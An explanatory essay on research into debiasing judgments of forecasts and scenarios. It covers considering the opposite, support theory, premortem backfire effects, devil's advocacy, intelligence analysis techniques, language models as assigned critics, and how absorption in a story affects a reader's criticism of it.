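*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) found that asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than the simpler instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The experiments tested how people interpret new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. A likely reason for the difference is that biased people already believe they are being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

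The bias in their first topic may be less common than psychologists once thought. A well-known earlier study, also co-written by Lord and Lepper, found that people who read mixed evidence end up with more extreme opinions. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) reports that this happens, but infrequently. The comparison between the two instructions still holds, though fewer readers may need either one.

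Law provides a better test, because lawyers have to forecast what a court will do. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave 468 American law students the same personal-injury case and randomly assigned each to represent the plaintiff or the defendant. Students tended to predict outcomes that favoured their own client. Half had to list the weaknesses of their case, which reduced the bias in their predictions. This helped even the students who were most biased to begin with, those with a strong dislike of ambiguity. It did not change what students considered a fair settlement.

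This design can show whether the exercise reduces bias or just lowers every estimate. Lawyers for the plaintiff and the defendant tend to err in opposite directions, so lowering all their estimates would not bring the two sides together.

The result may not hold outside the classroom. Stark and Milyavsky describe an earlier simulation in which the same exercise was highly effective, and a later study of practising lawyers with real cases in which it failed. The later study's researchers suspected that people with more at stake resist such exercises. If so, the exercise may help a reader with no stake in a scenario more than someone who has spent a year defending it in public.

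Stark and Milyavsky cite a 1985 experiment in which thinking about opposing reasons made business students less overconfident about the job offers they would receive. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have seen. They found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested figure moved less towards it. Readers can use this when a forecast gives a probability or date, by writing down why it might be wrong before making their own estimate.

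### Unpacking the word "fails"

Support theory, which Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains why naming failures can change an estimate. In their account, people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and its judged probability is its share of the total:

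judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description into separate ways it could happen usually raises its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others easier to picture. Suppose a reader gives the vaccine's arrival a support of 6 and "it doesn't arrive" a support of 4, so that arrival looks 60% likely. The reader then replaces "it doesn't arrive" with a failed trial, a cautious regulator and a late factory, which have supports of 3, 2 and 4. Failure now has a support of 9, and the reader's estimate of the chance of arrival drops to 6 out of 15, or 40%, even though nothing about the vaccine has changed.

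Whether the lower estimate is more accurate depends on what the original one left out. A scenario describes success in detail and barely mentions failure, so listing the ways it could fail makes the comparison fairer. But listing other ways it could succeed, such as an emergency approval or a second manufacturer, would raise the estimate again. Readers who are judging the outcome, not the exact path to it, should list both.

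Readers may also count the same failure twice, since "the factory is late" and "the vials run out" may be one event. They can avoid this by sorting failures according to the step at which the story first breaks down. The earlier estimates for the vaccine story give a 30% chance that it breaks down at the trial, 10.5% at approval, 11.9% at the order and 19% at delivery. These add up to 71.4%, which leaves a 29% chance that the whole story happens, the same result as multiplying the steps.

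### The branches nobody draws

A list of failures can look complete when it isn't. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram in which each branch is a way for something to go wrong. The tree gave reasons why a car won't start, and people estimated the share of cases that belonged to each branch, including one labelled "all other problems". Other people saw the same tree without some of its main branches and hardly noticed what was missing. Their share for "all other problems" should have grown by everything the missing branches had held, but it grew by far less.

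Suppose the named branches of a full tree account for 90% of the cases in which a car fails, and "all other problems" accounts for 10%. If someone removes branches worth 40%, "all other problems" should rise to 50%. A person who raises it only to 15% has left out 35% of the cases.

Some of this may be reasonable trust, since a diagram made by someone who knows about cars ought to include the main causes. A scenario deserves less trust because its writer chooses events that carry the story forward. It shows one branch, and the reader has to supply the others. *Known Unknowns* (2015) gives a political example from before the Iraq war, when the Bush administration promoted the hypothesis that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. Overconfidence may have come partly from observers seeking evidence that confirmed the hypothesis and giving that evidence too much weight.

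The reader's own list also leaves out some ways the scenario could fail. A simple remedy is to add an entry for "something I haven't thought of" and give it a non-negligible probability. This should be a single entry for the whole scenario, because separate entries for each step add up quickly, as Kaufman found with his cryonics estimate.

### When a long list backfires

There is some evidence that listing twelve ways a scenario could fail raises confidence in it instead of lowering it. In Sanna and Schwarz's *Integrating Temporal Biases* (2004), 227 psychology students rated their chances in a real exam on 11-point scales. Some first listed three or twelve things that might lead them to do well or badly, and others listed nothing.

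| When they were asked | Listed nothing | Listed three | Listed twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before the exam | 8.2 | 6.9 (ways to fail) | 7.0 (ways to succeed) |
| Minutes before the exam | 7.0 | 8.2 (ways to succeed) | 8.0 (ways to fail) |

Students who had tried to think of twelve ways to fail were more confident minutes before the exam than students who had thought of none. Those asked for twelve thoughts came up with 9.9 on average and found the task much harder than those asked for three.

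Sanna and Schwarz argue that when people struggle to think of ways a scenario could fail, they take the difficulty as evidence that there are few. They built on a 1991 experiment led by Schwarz, in which people who recalled twelve occasions when they had been assertive judged themselves less assertive than people who recalled six. *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, applied the idea to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that one knew all along what would happen.

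The exam study shows the same thing. Students who had done well said afterwards that they would have predicted 9.5. Others who had done well said 6.7 after listing three ways to fail, but 9.2 after listing twelve.

If this is right, a reader who tries to list twelve flaws in a scenario may end up trusting it more. But the evidence is weak, because the 227 students were spread over 20 groups, with only about 11 people in each.

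Sanna, the lead researcher, left the University of Michigan in 2012, according to Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012), some months after the psychologist Uri Simonsohn reported "odd statistical patterns" in Sanna's work. Journals later retracted eight of his papers. Neither university publicly explained what it had found, and Orthopedics This Week notes that Simonsohn had no evidence that Sanna's co-authors manipulated data.

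In Replicability-Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack examined nine of Sanna's results on ease of recall from papers that remained in print, including *When Debiasing Backfires*. All nine effects were larger than one standard deviation, while a meta-analysis had put the typical effect at around 0.4. He calculated that chance was very unlikely to explain why Sanna's effects were so much larger than other researchers'. Schimmack adds that attempts to repeat the basic effect with larger samples have failed, and that nobody has credibly replicated Sanna's experiments.

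Schwarz replied that he had no reason to doubt the pattern, since many other studies agree with it. In his view, the theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, which varies with the topic and the people. He also stressed that the effect depends on how hard the task feels, not on how many examples people must produce. If a task is too obviously difficult, people blame the task and conclude nothing about themselves. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any study that finds no effect may have asked for the wrong number of examples.

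Some evidence for a backfire doesn't depend on Sanna. Jørgensen's *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* reports four experiments with software professionals, who tend to underestimate how much work a project will take. The results supported the idea that in some situations identifying more risks makes these professionals more optimistic and more confident. Perhaps people who have named a risk to their own project feel they have it under control. If so, the finding may not apply to a stranger's scenario, which the reader can't control.

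Many guides assume that finding many risks lowers confidence. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy, illustrates the value of a premortem with a team whose confidence falls from 90% to 70% after it finds ten serious risks. The example is plausible, because a group can share the work of finding ten, but it is only an illustration.

Stopping at three or so reasons avoids the problem if the difficulty of listing many does backfire. If it doesn't, readers miss only the reasons they would have found with more effort. Writing one or two objections to each step of the story is an easier way to find those than producing a dozen about the whole. No experiment described here shows that three is the best number. Koriat and colleagues found about three reasons per question helpful, and Sanna and Schwarz compared three with twelve, so the numbers in between are untested.

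However long the list is, a reader who gets stuck should ask why. If someone who knows the vaccine business well can't think of a fourth way for the plan to fail, that is some evidence that the plan has few ways to fail. If someone who knows nothing about the business gets stuck, it only reflects their lack of knowledge.

### The author's list or the reader's own

Some authors list ways their own scenario could fail. This spares readers the struggle of thinking of failures themselves, and the list can include some that only a specialist would know. But an author who believes the scenario may choose objections that are easy to answer, or miss failures that didn't occur to them while writing. The list can also make readers more trusting, since people tend to believe someone who admits doubts.

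Experiments give only indirect evidence on whether readers should list the possible failures themselves or read a list someone else has written. Lord and colleagues found that telling people to consider the opposite and giving them material that made the opposite possibilities more obvious both worked better than telling them to be fair. Work on role-playing gives some reason to prefer the reader's own list. In 1956 the psychologists Bert King and Irving Janis found that people who improvised a speech against their own opinion changed their minds more than people who read one from a script. However, a larger change of opinion doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, and results from speeches may not apply to forecasts.

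Given the weaknesses of both lists, readers can write two or three objections of their own before the author's list narrows their thinking, then read that list for what they missed. An objection from a knowledgeable critic that appears on neither list deserves particular attention, because it shows that both lists missed a way the scenario could fail. Researchers have also tested ready-made counterarguments presented alongside arguments about AI risk, which is closer to what a reader of AI scenarios would see.

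None of this shows whether a reader's confidence ought to fall. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a 2024 study in which calibration training improved the estimates of overconfident intelligence analysts but made underconfident ones even less confident on some tasks. Someone who starts by giving a scenario a 2% chance and then lists three reasons it will fail is arguing for what they already believe. To consider the opposite, that reader would list three ways it could come true.

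## Do assigned critics improve the judgment of groups and analysts?

People who look for flaws in their own judgment find few and give them little weight. Organisations have tried to overcome this by assigning the search to someone else, through devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry.

### How a session runs

Suppose four officials must plan for the vaccine that a newspaper expects by winter. In devil's advocacy, two of them write a recommendation, such as booking clinics for November, and list the facts and assumptions behind it. The other two attack it. They might say that it assumes the regulator will approve the vaccine, or that nobody has checked the factory's suppliers, but they don't have to suggest a better plan. The first two revise the recommendation, the critics attack the new version, and this continues until all four accept the result.

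In dialectical inquiry, the critics start by reversing their colleagues' assumptions. If their colleagues assumed quick approval and reliable deliveries, the critics assume slow approval and late deliveries, and work out the best plan for that case. The two pairs debate until they agree on which assumptions to believe before writing a recommendation together.

Researchers often compare these methods with consensus, in which the group discusses the problem openly and looks for a decision that everyone can support. Members may disagree, but nobody is assigned to. Other experiments use the "expert approach", in which people receive a specialist's recommendation. This is an easier test for a critic to pass, and passing it doesn't show that an assigned critic is better than ordinary discussion.

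### Experiments with managers and students

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in a laboratory. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept the decision.

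Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison over several sessions with fast-rising middle managers. The groups with critics again made better decisions but their members accepted them less readily, and practice helped.

A decision may fail if people resent it and carry it out badly. *Uncovering hidden profiles* also raises this concern, in an experiment on teams whose members each held different pieces of the relevant information. Teams with a devil's advocate chose better than teams that discussed freely, but they also had more personal friction, which could make the choice harder to put into practice. Someone who only wants to know how likely a forecast is can ignore this drawback, because they don't need anyone to carry out a decision.

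It is less clear that the gains apply to forecasts. A business case has no answer key, so "better" recommendations are the ones that judges rated more highly. A judge may well prefer a plan that discusses its risks, whether or not those risks would have materialised. The ratings also don't measure calibration, since a team can list its assumptions very well and still be far too sure of its conclusion.

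Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, tried to explain the gains by comparing each group's work with what its members could do alone. Groups with critics did better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. A critic may therefore help a group use what its more capable members know. This is a modest result, though, because a group could beat its average member just by adopting the view of its best one.

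It is still unclear whether critics should also offer an alternative. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but the devil's advocacy groups took longer to produce their plans.

Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, combined the results of the laboratory experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Devil's advocacy did better than the expert approach, but dialectical inquiry did not clearly do so. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in a review of research on team conflict, summarise Schwenk's finding as being about individuals, who made better judgments after exposure to a devil's advocate. That is encouraging for people reading alone, since their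 position is much like that of someone given a specialist's recommendation.

Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls the evidence on devil's advocates mixed. He also describes an experiment by Sniezek and Henry that is closer to forecasting than any business case. Students saw 14 months of sales figures for a campus shop and predicted the next month's sales, first alone and then as a group. Groups either debated opposing views, sought a consensus, let one member decide or used the Delphi method, in which people revise their estimates without meeting face to face. The predictions can be checked against actual sales, and the average of the members' first estimates gives a benchmark that any discussion ought to beat. With only four groups of five students, however, the experiment was too small to establish which kind of discussion works best.

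### Sincere dissent and role-played dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued for decades that assigning a critic is a poor substitute for having someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants decided how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant saw arguments that seemed to come from three other people but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people shared the participant's preference for a low award. In some groups, the third, B, preferred a high one. B's arguments were always the same, but half of the time they were presented as B's own opinion, and otherwise B was said to be playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request.

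Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their existing view, and did little of the broader thinking that sincere dissent is known to provoke. The arguments were the same, so the difference must come from what participants believed about the person making them.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether devil's advocates are less effective than sincere dissenters because nobody knows what the advocates really think. Participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate privately disagreed with it, or did not know either way. A sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates, judged by the number and quality of the solutions that participants came up with. Even an advocate known to believe the assigned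 position was less effective, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the challenge.

Nemeth gives part of the reason in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. A person can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Even a good reply can't change the mind of someone who never believed the argument they were making, so there is little to gain from thinking hard about it.

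Another possible reason is that only sincere disagreement is itself evidence that a forecast is flawed. Suppose a colleague would object to a forecast 60% of the time if it were seriously flawed and 20% of the time if it were sound. An objection from this colleague triples the odds that the forecast is flawed, even before anyone hears the details. An assigned critic always objects, so only the content of the objection can change the odds. Listeners may therefore be right to give no weight to the fact that an assigned critic objects, and go wrong only if they also ignore the arguments.

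Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared genuine dissent with devil's advocacy in groups of three that were choosing between alternatives. In some groups, all three members had preferred the same alternative beforehand, while others had a majority and a minority. Some groups used devil's advocacy and some did not. Genuine dissent was better than devil's advocacy at preventing groups from looking mainly for facts that supported their choice. The researchers attributed part of the effect to confidence. Presumably a group that knows it is divided feels less sure, and so has a reason to keep looking.

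These results don't contradict the management experiments, which mostly compared an assigned critic with no critic. An assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees. Nemeth's experiments counted thoughts and solutions, so they don't show that sincere dissent makes estimates more accurate. Nemeth stresses that a dissenter frees people to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong.

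### The techniques taught to intelligence analysts

American intelligence agencies expanded their teaching of structured analytic techniques after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. These techniques are set procedures that make analysts write out their reasoning and consider alternatives. They include devil's advocacy and the premortem, but researchers have paid most attention to the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA.

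An analyst using this technique lists every plausible explanation for a situation and all the relevant evidence, then draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time and marks whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, so that no hypothesis gets special treatment. Evidence that fits every hypothesis doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then tries to disprove the hypotheses and favours the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

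In effect, the table does the job of the assigned critic, but simply counting the inconsistent entries can mislead the analyst. Suppose two pieces of evidence count against hypothesis A, each twice as likely if B is true, and one counts against B, being ten times as likely if A is true. Counting favours B, which has only one mark against it. But if the pieces of evidence are independent, together they multiply the odds in favour of A by 10 / (2 × 2), or 2.5. Counting also ignores how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence arrived.

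Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not on a task for which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Those trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, was mixed. Some evidence also suggested that it made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

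In *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2019), Martha Whitesmith found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people see evidence. Order matters to readers of scenarios too, since the writer decides what they learn first.

*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the technique with others from the same cohort who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained ones gave slightly more accurate and more coherent probabilities. Both groups' estimates changed with how finely a question divided the possibilities, which is known as an unpacking effect. Mandel and Dhami also worked on the 2019 study, which had a very similar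 design, so the two studies are not independent evidence that the technique fails.

The researchers then corrected the analysts' answers mathematically, without asking them to think again. They first made each analyst's probabilities coherent. Suppose an analyst gives 40%, 30%, 30% and 20% to four hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true. These probabilities add up to 120%, but they should add up to 100%. The nearest set that adds up to 100% is 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%, with five points taken off each. They then averaged the corrected answers of different analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61%.

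Averaging works so well because people make different mistakes. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose the evidence warrants a 40% chance, and three people say 30%, 50% and 70%. In squared percentage points, their errors are 100, 100 and 900, an average of about 367. The average of their estimates, 50%, has a squared error of 100. The difference, about 267, is the variance of the three estimates. Averaging achieves this reduction without anyone criticising the others or changing their mind. It doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, such as the optimism of three friends who have all just read the same gripping article.

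In a 2016 RAND assessment, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce pointed out that the agencies had seldom checked whether the techniques worked. They compared intelligence reports that had used the techniques with others on similar subjects, and found that the former tended to consider a wider range of outcomes. That is an advantage if the analysts would otherwise have overlooked something. But it does not show that the reports were right more often, and analysts who chose to use the techniques may have been more thorough anyway.

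Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018) argue in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* that most techniques aim to correct an error in one direction, such as overconfidence, although people can also err in the opposite direction. Agencies don't measure whether a technique meant to reduce overconfidence has made analysts underconfident. Devil's advocacy corrects in only one direction by design, because the advocate attacks whatever the group favours, equally hard whether the group is right or wrong. Its value therefore depends on how often groups start out too sure.

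Chang and colleagues also doubted that splitting a judgment into many small ones makes it more reliable. A table of five hypotheses and twenty pieces of evidence requires a hundred judgments, one per cell, and each adds some random error. Nobody had run the experiments needed to tell whether these errors cancel out or accumulate. The same doubt applies to a reader who splits a scenario into twenty steps.

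### Language models as the critic

A person who plays devil's advocate may argue half-heartedly or annoy colleagues. Several research teams have given the role to language models because the models have no working relationships to damage.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, asked 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a prediction from an AI system that was often wrong. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous crimes out of its training data, and it was right less than half of the time on such defendants. In most groups, a separate, older language model, GPT-3.5, joined the discussion as a critic. Depending on the group, it challenged either the majority's view or the AI system's prediction, and it either asked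 a few questions at the start or responded throughout.

| Critic | Effect on groups' accuracy, compared with no critic |
|---|---|
| Challenges the AI prediction throughout | Improvement of 0.135 standard deviations |
| Challenges the AI prediction at the start | No significant effect |
| Challenges the majority throughout | No significant effect |
| Challenges the majority at the start | No significant effect |

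The single improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). If the critics had no effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one such result about 19% of the time. Even if the gain is real, it is no more than about seven percentage points of accuracy. The traditional kind of critic, which challenged the majority view, produced no measurable improvement.

The critics also did little to help groups follow the AI system when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. No version significantly changed how often groups followed wrong predictions. Groups whose critic questioned the AI system at the start followed its correct predictions slightly more often, though this could be due to chance. Most of the gain in accuracy came from defendants similar to those in the system's training data, and the improvement on unfamiliar cases was not reliable. If that pattern is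 general, critics would help less when people judge stories about unprecedented events.

Participants whose critic kept challenging the AI system made the most accurate predictions but felt the least successful, and they rated their teammates' contributions as less useful. They may have found the constant argument uncomfortable. Some groups mocked critics that repeated themselves, and others ignored them. People's opinion of a critic is therefore a poor guide to whether it helped.

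Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found a much larger effect with a newer model, GPT-5. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. Everyone saw some of the facts, but each member also had private information that the group had to combine to find the best candidate. The model followed the discussion and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate when a group agreed too quickly. It didn't have the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't give away the answer.

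All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without the model (32.6%), in 26 of 46 (56.5%) when it wrote to the whole group, and in 26 of 46 when it wrote to members privately. The gain can't be attributed to devil's advocacy, because nearly every group also received a summary and many received prompts to speak.

The measure of accuracy also makes the gain harder to interpret. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were over four times as high in groups with the model. Some of the gain may therefore come from helping members to agree rather than to recognise the best candidate, even though a devil's advocate is meant to delay agreement. A better test would give some groups only the critic and also count the correct votes of individual members.

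Two other trials looked at how people experience such a critic. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) put 96 people into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and a "junior" who disagreed with them. Counterarguments from a model improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied. In another version, the model also presented the junior's private objections as its own. Juniors then took part more but felt less safe. The researchers did not set out to test whether decisions became more accurate.

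In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant said the model's objections made them feel less alone, but participants described its influence on the decisions as subtle. One thought it was better to save the energy if the outcome would be the same anyway.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that research on artificial devil's advocates has concentrated on tasks with verifiable answers. Such tasks are sensible for measuring accuracy, but the experiments provide little evidence about forecasts whose answers will not be known for years. On those forecasts, a model can keep producing plausible objections that nobody can show to be wrong.

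### A reader without a group

Much of what a critic does for a group is get quiet members to share what they know, which can't help someone reading alone. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, groups without the model mentioned an average of only 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate. A reader's nearest substitute is to consult someone whose knowledge differs from the author's, such as an engineer who has worked in the kind of factory the story describes.

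Written criticism can work without discussion, however. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* reports a 1984 experiment in which Schwenk had people devise strategies for a company in a case study. Some received an expert's report, some a devil's advocate's critique and some a counter-proposal, either on paper or on video. The critique reduced the influence of the expert's report on their final recommendations, but the counter-proposal did not. On paper, the critique also led people to think of more strategies than the report or the counter-proposal did. But those who read it came up with fewer ideas for the company's individual departments than people who had received no help, perhaps because it fixed their attention on the points in dispute.

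A direct critique of a scenario might therefore help a reader more than a rival forecast. The experiment doesn't show that the readers ended up closer to the truth, since the expert's report may have deserved its influence.

Nemeth's results suggest looking for critics who sincerely disagree. If someone who has studied the subject rejects the forecast, that is evidence against it, unless the reader searched specifically for a person who would. Almost any forecast has a sincere opponent somewhere, so finding one after a long search is nearly as uninformative as appointing one. Disagreement is stronger evidence when it comes from most of the specialists the reader happens to know, or from someone who usually agrees with the author.

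Readers who invent an objection to their own view in order to answer it may end up building support for that view, as Nemeth's participants did in response to a devil's advocate. They could guard against this by writing down the objection and waiting a day before replying, or by adjusting the estimate for the affected step before thinking of a rebuttal. No experiment described here tested either habit.

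A language model can act as an assigned critic at any time, but it will find something wrong with any scenario if asked to, so the fact that it objects is uninformative. As with a premortem, the reader can ask for arguments in both directions, preferably in separate conversations, and then check the facts behind both answers. This also partly addresses Chang and colleagues' complaint about techniques that push in only one direction.

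The mathematical corrections are the easiest for readers to use because they don't need a critic. A reader whose estimates break the conjunction rule can move them to the nearest coherent pair, so that 40% for an outcome and 50% for one path to it both become 45%. This removes the contradiction but doesn't show which estimate was wrong. Averaging needs other people, but they don't have to meet or argue. Two friends who write down their own estimates before hearing the reader's are enough to start with.

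## Does absorption in a story weaken a reader's criticism of it?

Listing objections, imagining failure and appointing a critic all require someone to think of a scenario's faults, and a reader who is engrossed in the scenario may think of fewer. Psychologists use "transportation" for the absorption of a reader's attention, imagination and feelings in a story, and "counterarguing" for thinking up objections while reading or listening. If transportation reduces counterarguing, a gripping scenario will get less criticism than an equally likely dull one, and it may matter whether readers correct for this before, during or after reading.

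### Measuring transportation

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) introduced the questionnaire that most researchers use or adapt to measure absorption. Readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, so the total ranges from 15 to 105. Some statements concern attention or emotion, such as "The narrative affected me emotionally", and four concern how vividly the reader pictured particular people in the story.

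Green and Brock tested a measure of absorption with "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death. They also wrote a version of the same length in which a clown blowing bubbles makes her giggle. Among 38 students, the murder story averaged 73.9 and the clown story 62.3. In a larger sample, absorption scores were almost unrelated to how much people enjoy thinking (a correlation of 0.09), so enjoying hard thinking doesn't seem to keep readers from getting absorbed.

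The questionnaire gives one total for the whole story, so it doesn't show how absorption changes along the way. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of the field, describes experiments in which film viewers' attention was more focused at suspenseful moments than at others. A long scenario probably also has less absorbing passages in which readers can think of objections.

### What absorbed readers believed

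In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students read the nine-page murder story. Some saw it laid out like a newspaper, with a note that the events had recently happened, and others like a literary magazine, with a note that it was a short story. Afterwards they answered questions on topics in the story. Two of these resemble a forecaster's questions. Students estimated how often someone in the United States is stabbed to death, with options from every 10 minutes to every month, and how often this happens at an Ohio mall, with options from once every 50 years to once a week.

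Each question had eight options. The two answers combined averaged 11.35 for the more absorbed half of the students and 10.26 for the less absorbed half, with higher numbers meaning more violence. The gap is about one step on one question, and it was barely statistically significant. Two later experiments with the same story found gaps in the same direction, and the three results together make chance an unlikely explanation.

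The labels made no difference to how absorbed students were, and no reliable difference to what they believed. About a third of the students got the label wrong or didn't know it. Among the 63 who remembered it correctly, the only difference was that those who thought they had read fiction rated violence as more common, the reverse of what one might expect. Green and Appel report that most later studies also found no effect of the label on absorption. In one experiment, though, readers who don't particularly enjoy thinking were more critical of weak arguments in a story when it was labelled as fact. A forecast is neither fact nor fiction, but readers who tell themselves "it's only a story" probably get little protection by doing so.

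These comparisons can't show that absorption changed anyone's mind, because people who already think malls are dangerous may find a murder in a mall more gripping. Green and Brock tested this by recording 50 students' beliefs five to nine weeks before the reading. Those beliefs did not predict absorption, but absorption predicted how far the students' views moved on psychiatric patients and on whether the world is just. Neither view is an estimate of how often something happens. Existing beliefs do sometimes affect absorption, though. Green and Appel cite an experiment in which people who believed in their own good luck were more absorbed by an advertisement about winning the lottery.

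Green and Brock's second experiment tested criticism more directly by asking 69 people to mark false notes in the story, meaning places that did not ring true. The more absorbed readers marked fewer. That fits the idea that absorption weakens criticism, but noticing false notes also makes it hard to stay absorbed. There is no agreed number of false notes in a true story about a murder, so the less absorbed readers may have been more observant or just more inclined to find fault.

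Only an experiment that changes absorption can settle the direction of causation. Telling readers to imagine themselves as an actor playing the main character did not make them more absorbed. In the fourth experiment, with 258 people, some readers had to look out for words that a fourth-grader (aged nine or ten) would not understand. They became less absorbed and agreed less with the beliefs that the story implied. This is the best evidence in the series that absorption affects belief, but people looking for hard words also take in less of the plot. These readers may have agreed less because they had followed less of the story, without criticising it.

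### Attention or ease

Green and Brock's explanation builds on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it. Someone who reads that the regulator approved the vaccine by summer accepts it at first. To doubt it, they have to stop, recall how long approvals usually take, and compare. A reader who wants to know whether the factory will deliver on time has less attention to spare for this and less desire to stop reading.

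Green and Brock asked students to list their thoughts about the murder. The researchers had planned to sort the thoughts into favourable and unfavourable ones, as is done with essays, but could not, because the students reacted to the events instead of raising objections. Students wrote things like "Horrifying", or worried about the victim's sister. The story had never stated the beliefs that the researchers were measuring, so students had no claim to object to.

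Green and Brock also suggest two ways a story could persuade without weakening a reader's criticism. Reading about an event can feel like living through it, and readers may adopt the views of characters they like. If these effects are strong, a reader could remain fully critical and still be persuaded.

A rival explanation is that stories persuade because they are easy to understand. Green and Appel cite a meta-analysis in which people understood and remembered stories better than explanatory texts, and people tend to judge statements as truer when they are easy to process. In a well-made scenario, each step prepares the reader for the next, so the reader may think the scenario is likely because it is easy to follow.

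Researchers have tried to test this by making a text harder to read, with inconsistent results. In one experiment, a blurry font made an advertisement more absorbing, perhaps because people tried harder. In others, easier text was more absorbing. One team found both results and proposes that ease makes people more confident in whatever reaction they are having, so a dull story becomes less absorbing and a good one more absorbing. Most of these experiments measured absorption and not criticism, so they don't show which explanation is right.

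The two explanations call for different corrections. If the story only uses up attention, objections should come more easily once it ends, so a reader can wait until then to criticize it. If the story persuades by being easy to picture, waiting helps little, because it is still easy to picture the next day. The reader would instead need to make other outcomes equally easy to picture, as unpacking does.

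Green and Appel's review describes two other relevant findings. Krause and Rucker found signs that people weigh arguments less carefully when they meet them in a story. Weak arguments seemed more persuasive in a story, while strong ones were more persuasive as plain facts. This supports the idea that stories weaken criticism, but it also means that a story can make a well-founded forecast less persuasive than plain facts would. Dahlstrom found that people judged a claim truer if it caused something later in the plot. The difference lasted two weeks and did not depend on how absorbed they had been. Almost every step in a scenario causes a later one, so the steps might seem more credible even to a bored reader.

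### The size of the effects

*The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) combined 132 effect sizes from 76 published and unpublished articles. Among people exposed to a story, the average correlation between absorption in the story and agreement with it was 0.33, so the two share about 11% of their variance (0.33 squared). Part of that correlation will come from people becoming absorbed because they already agreed.

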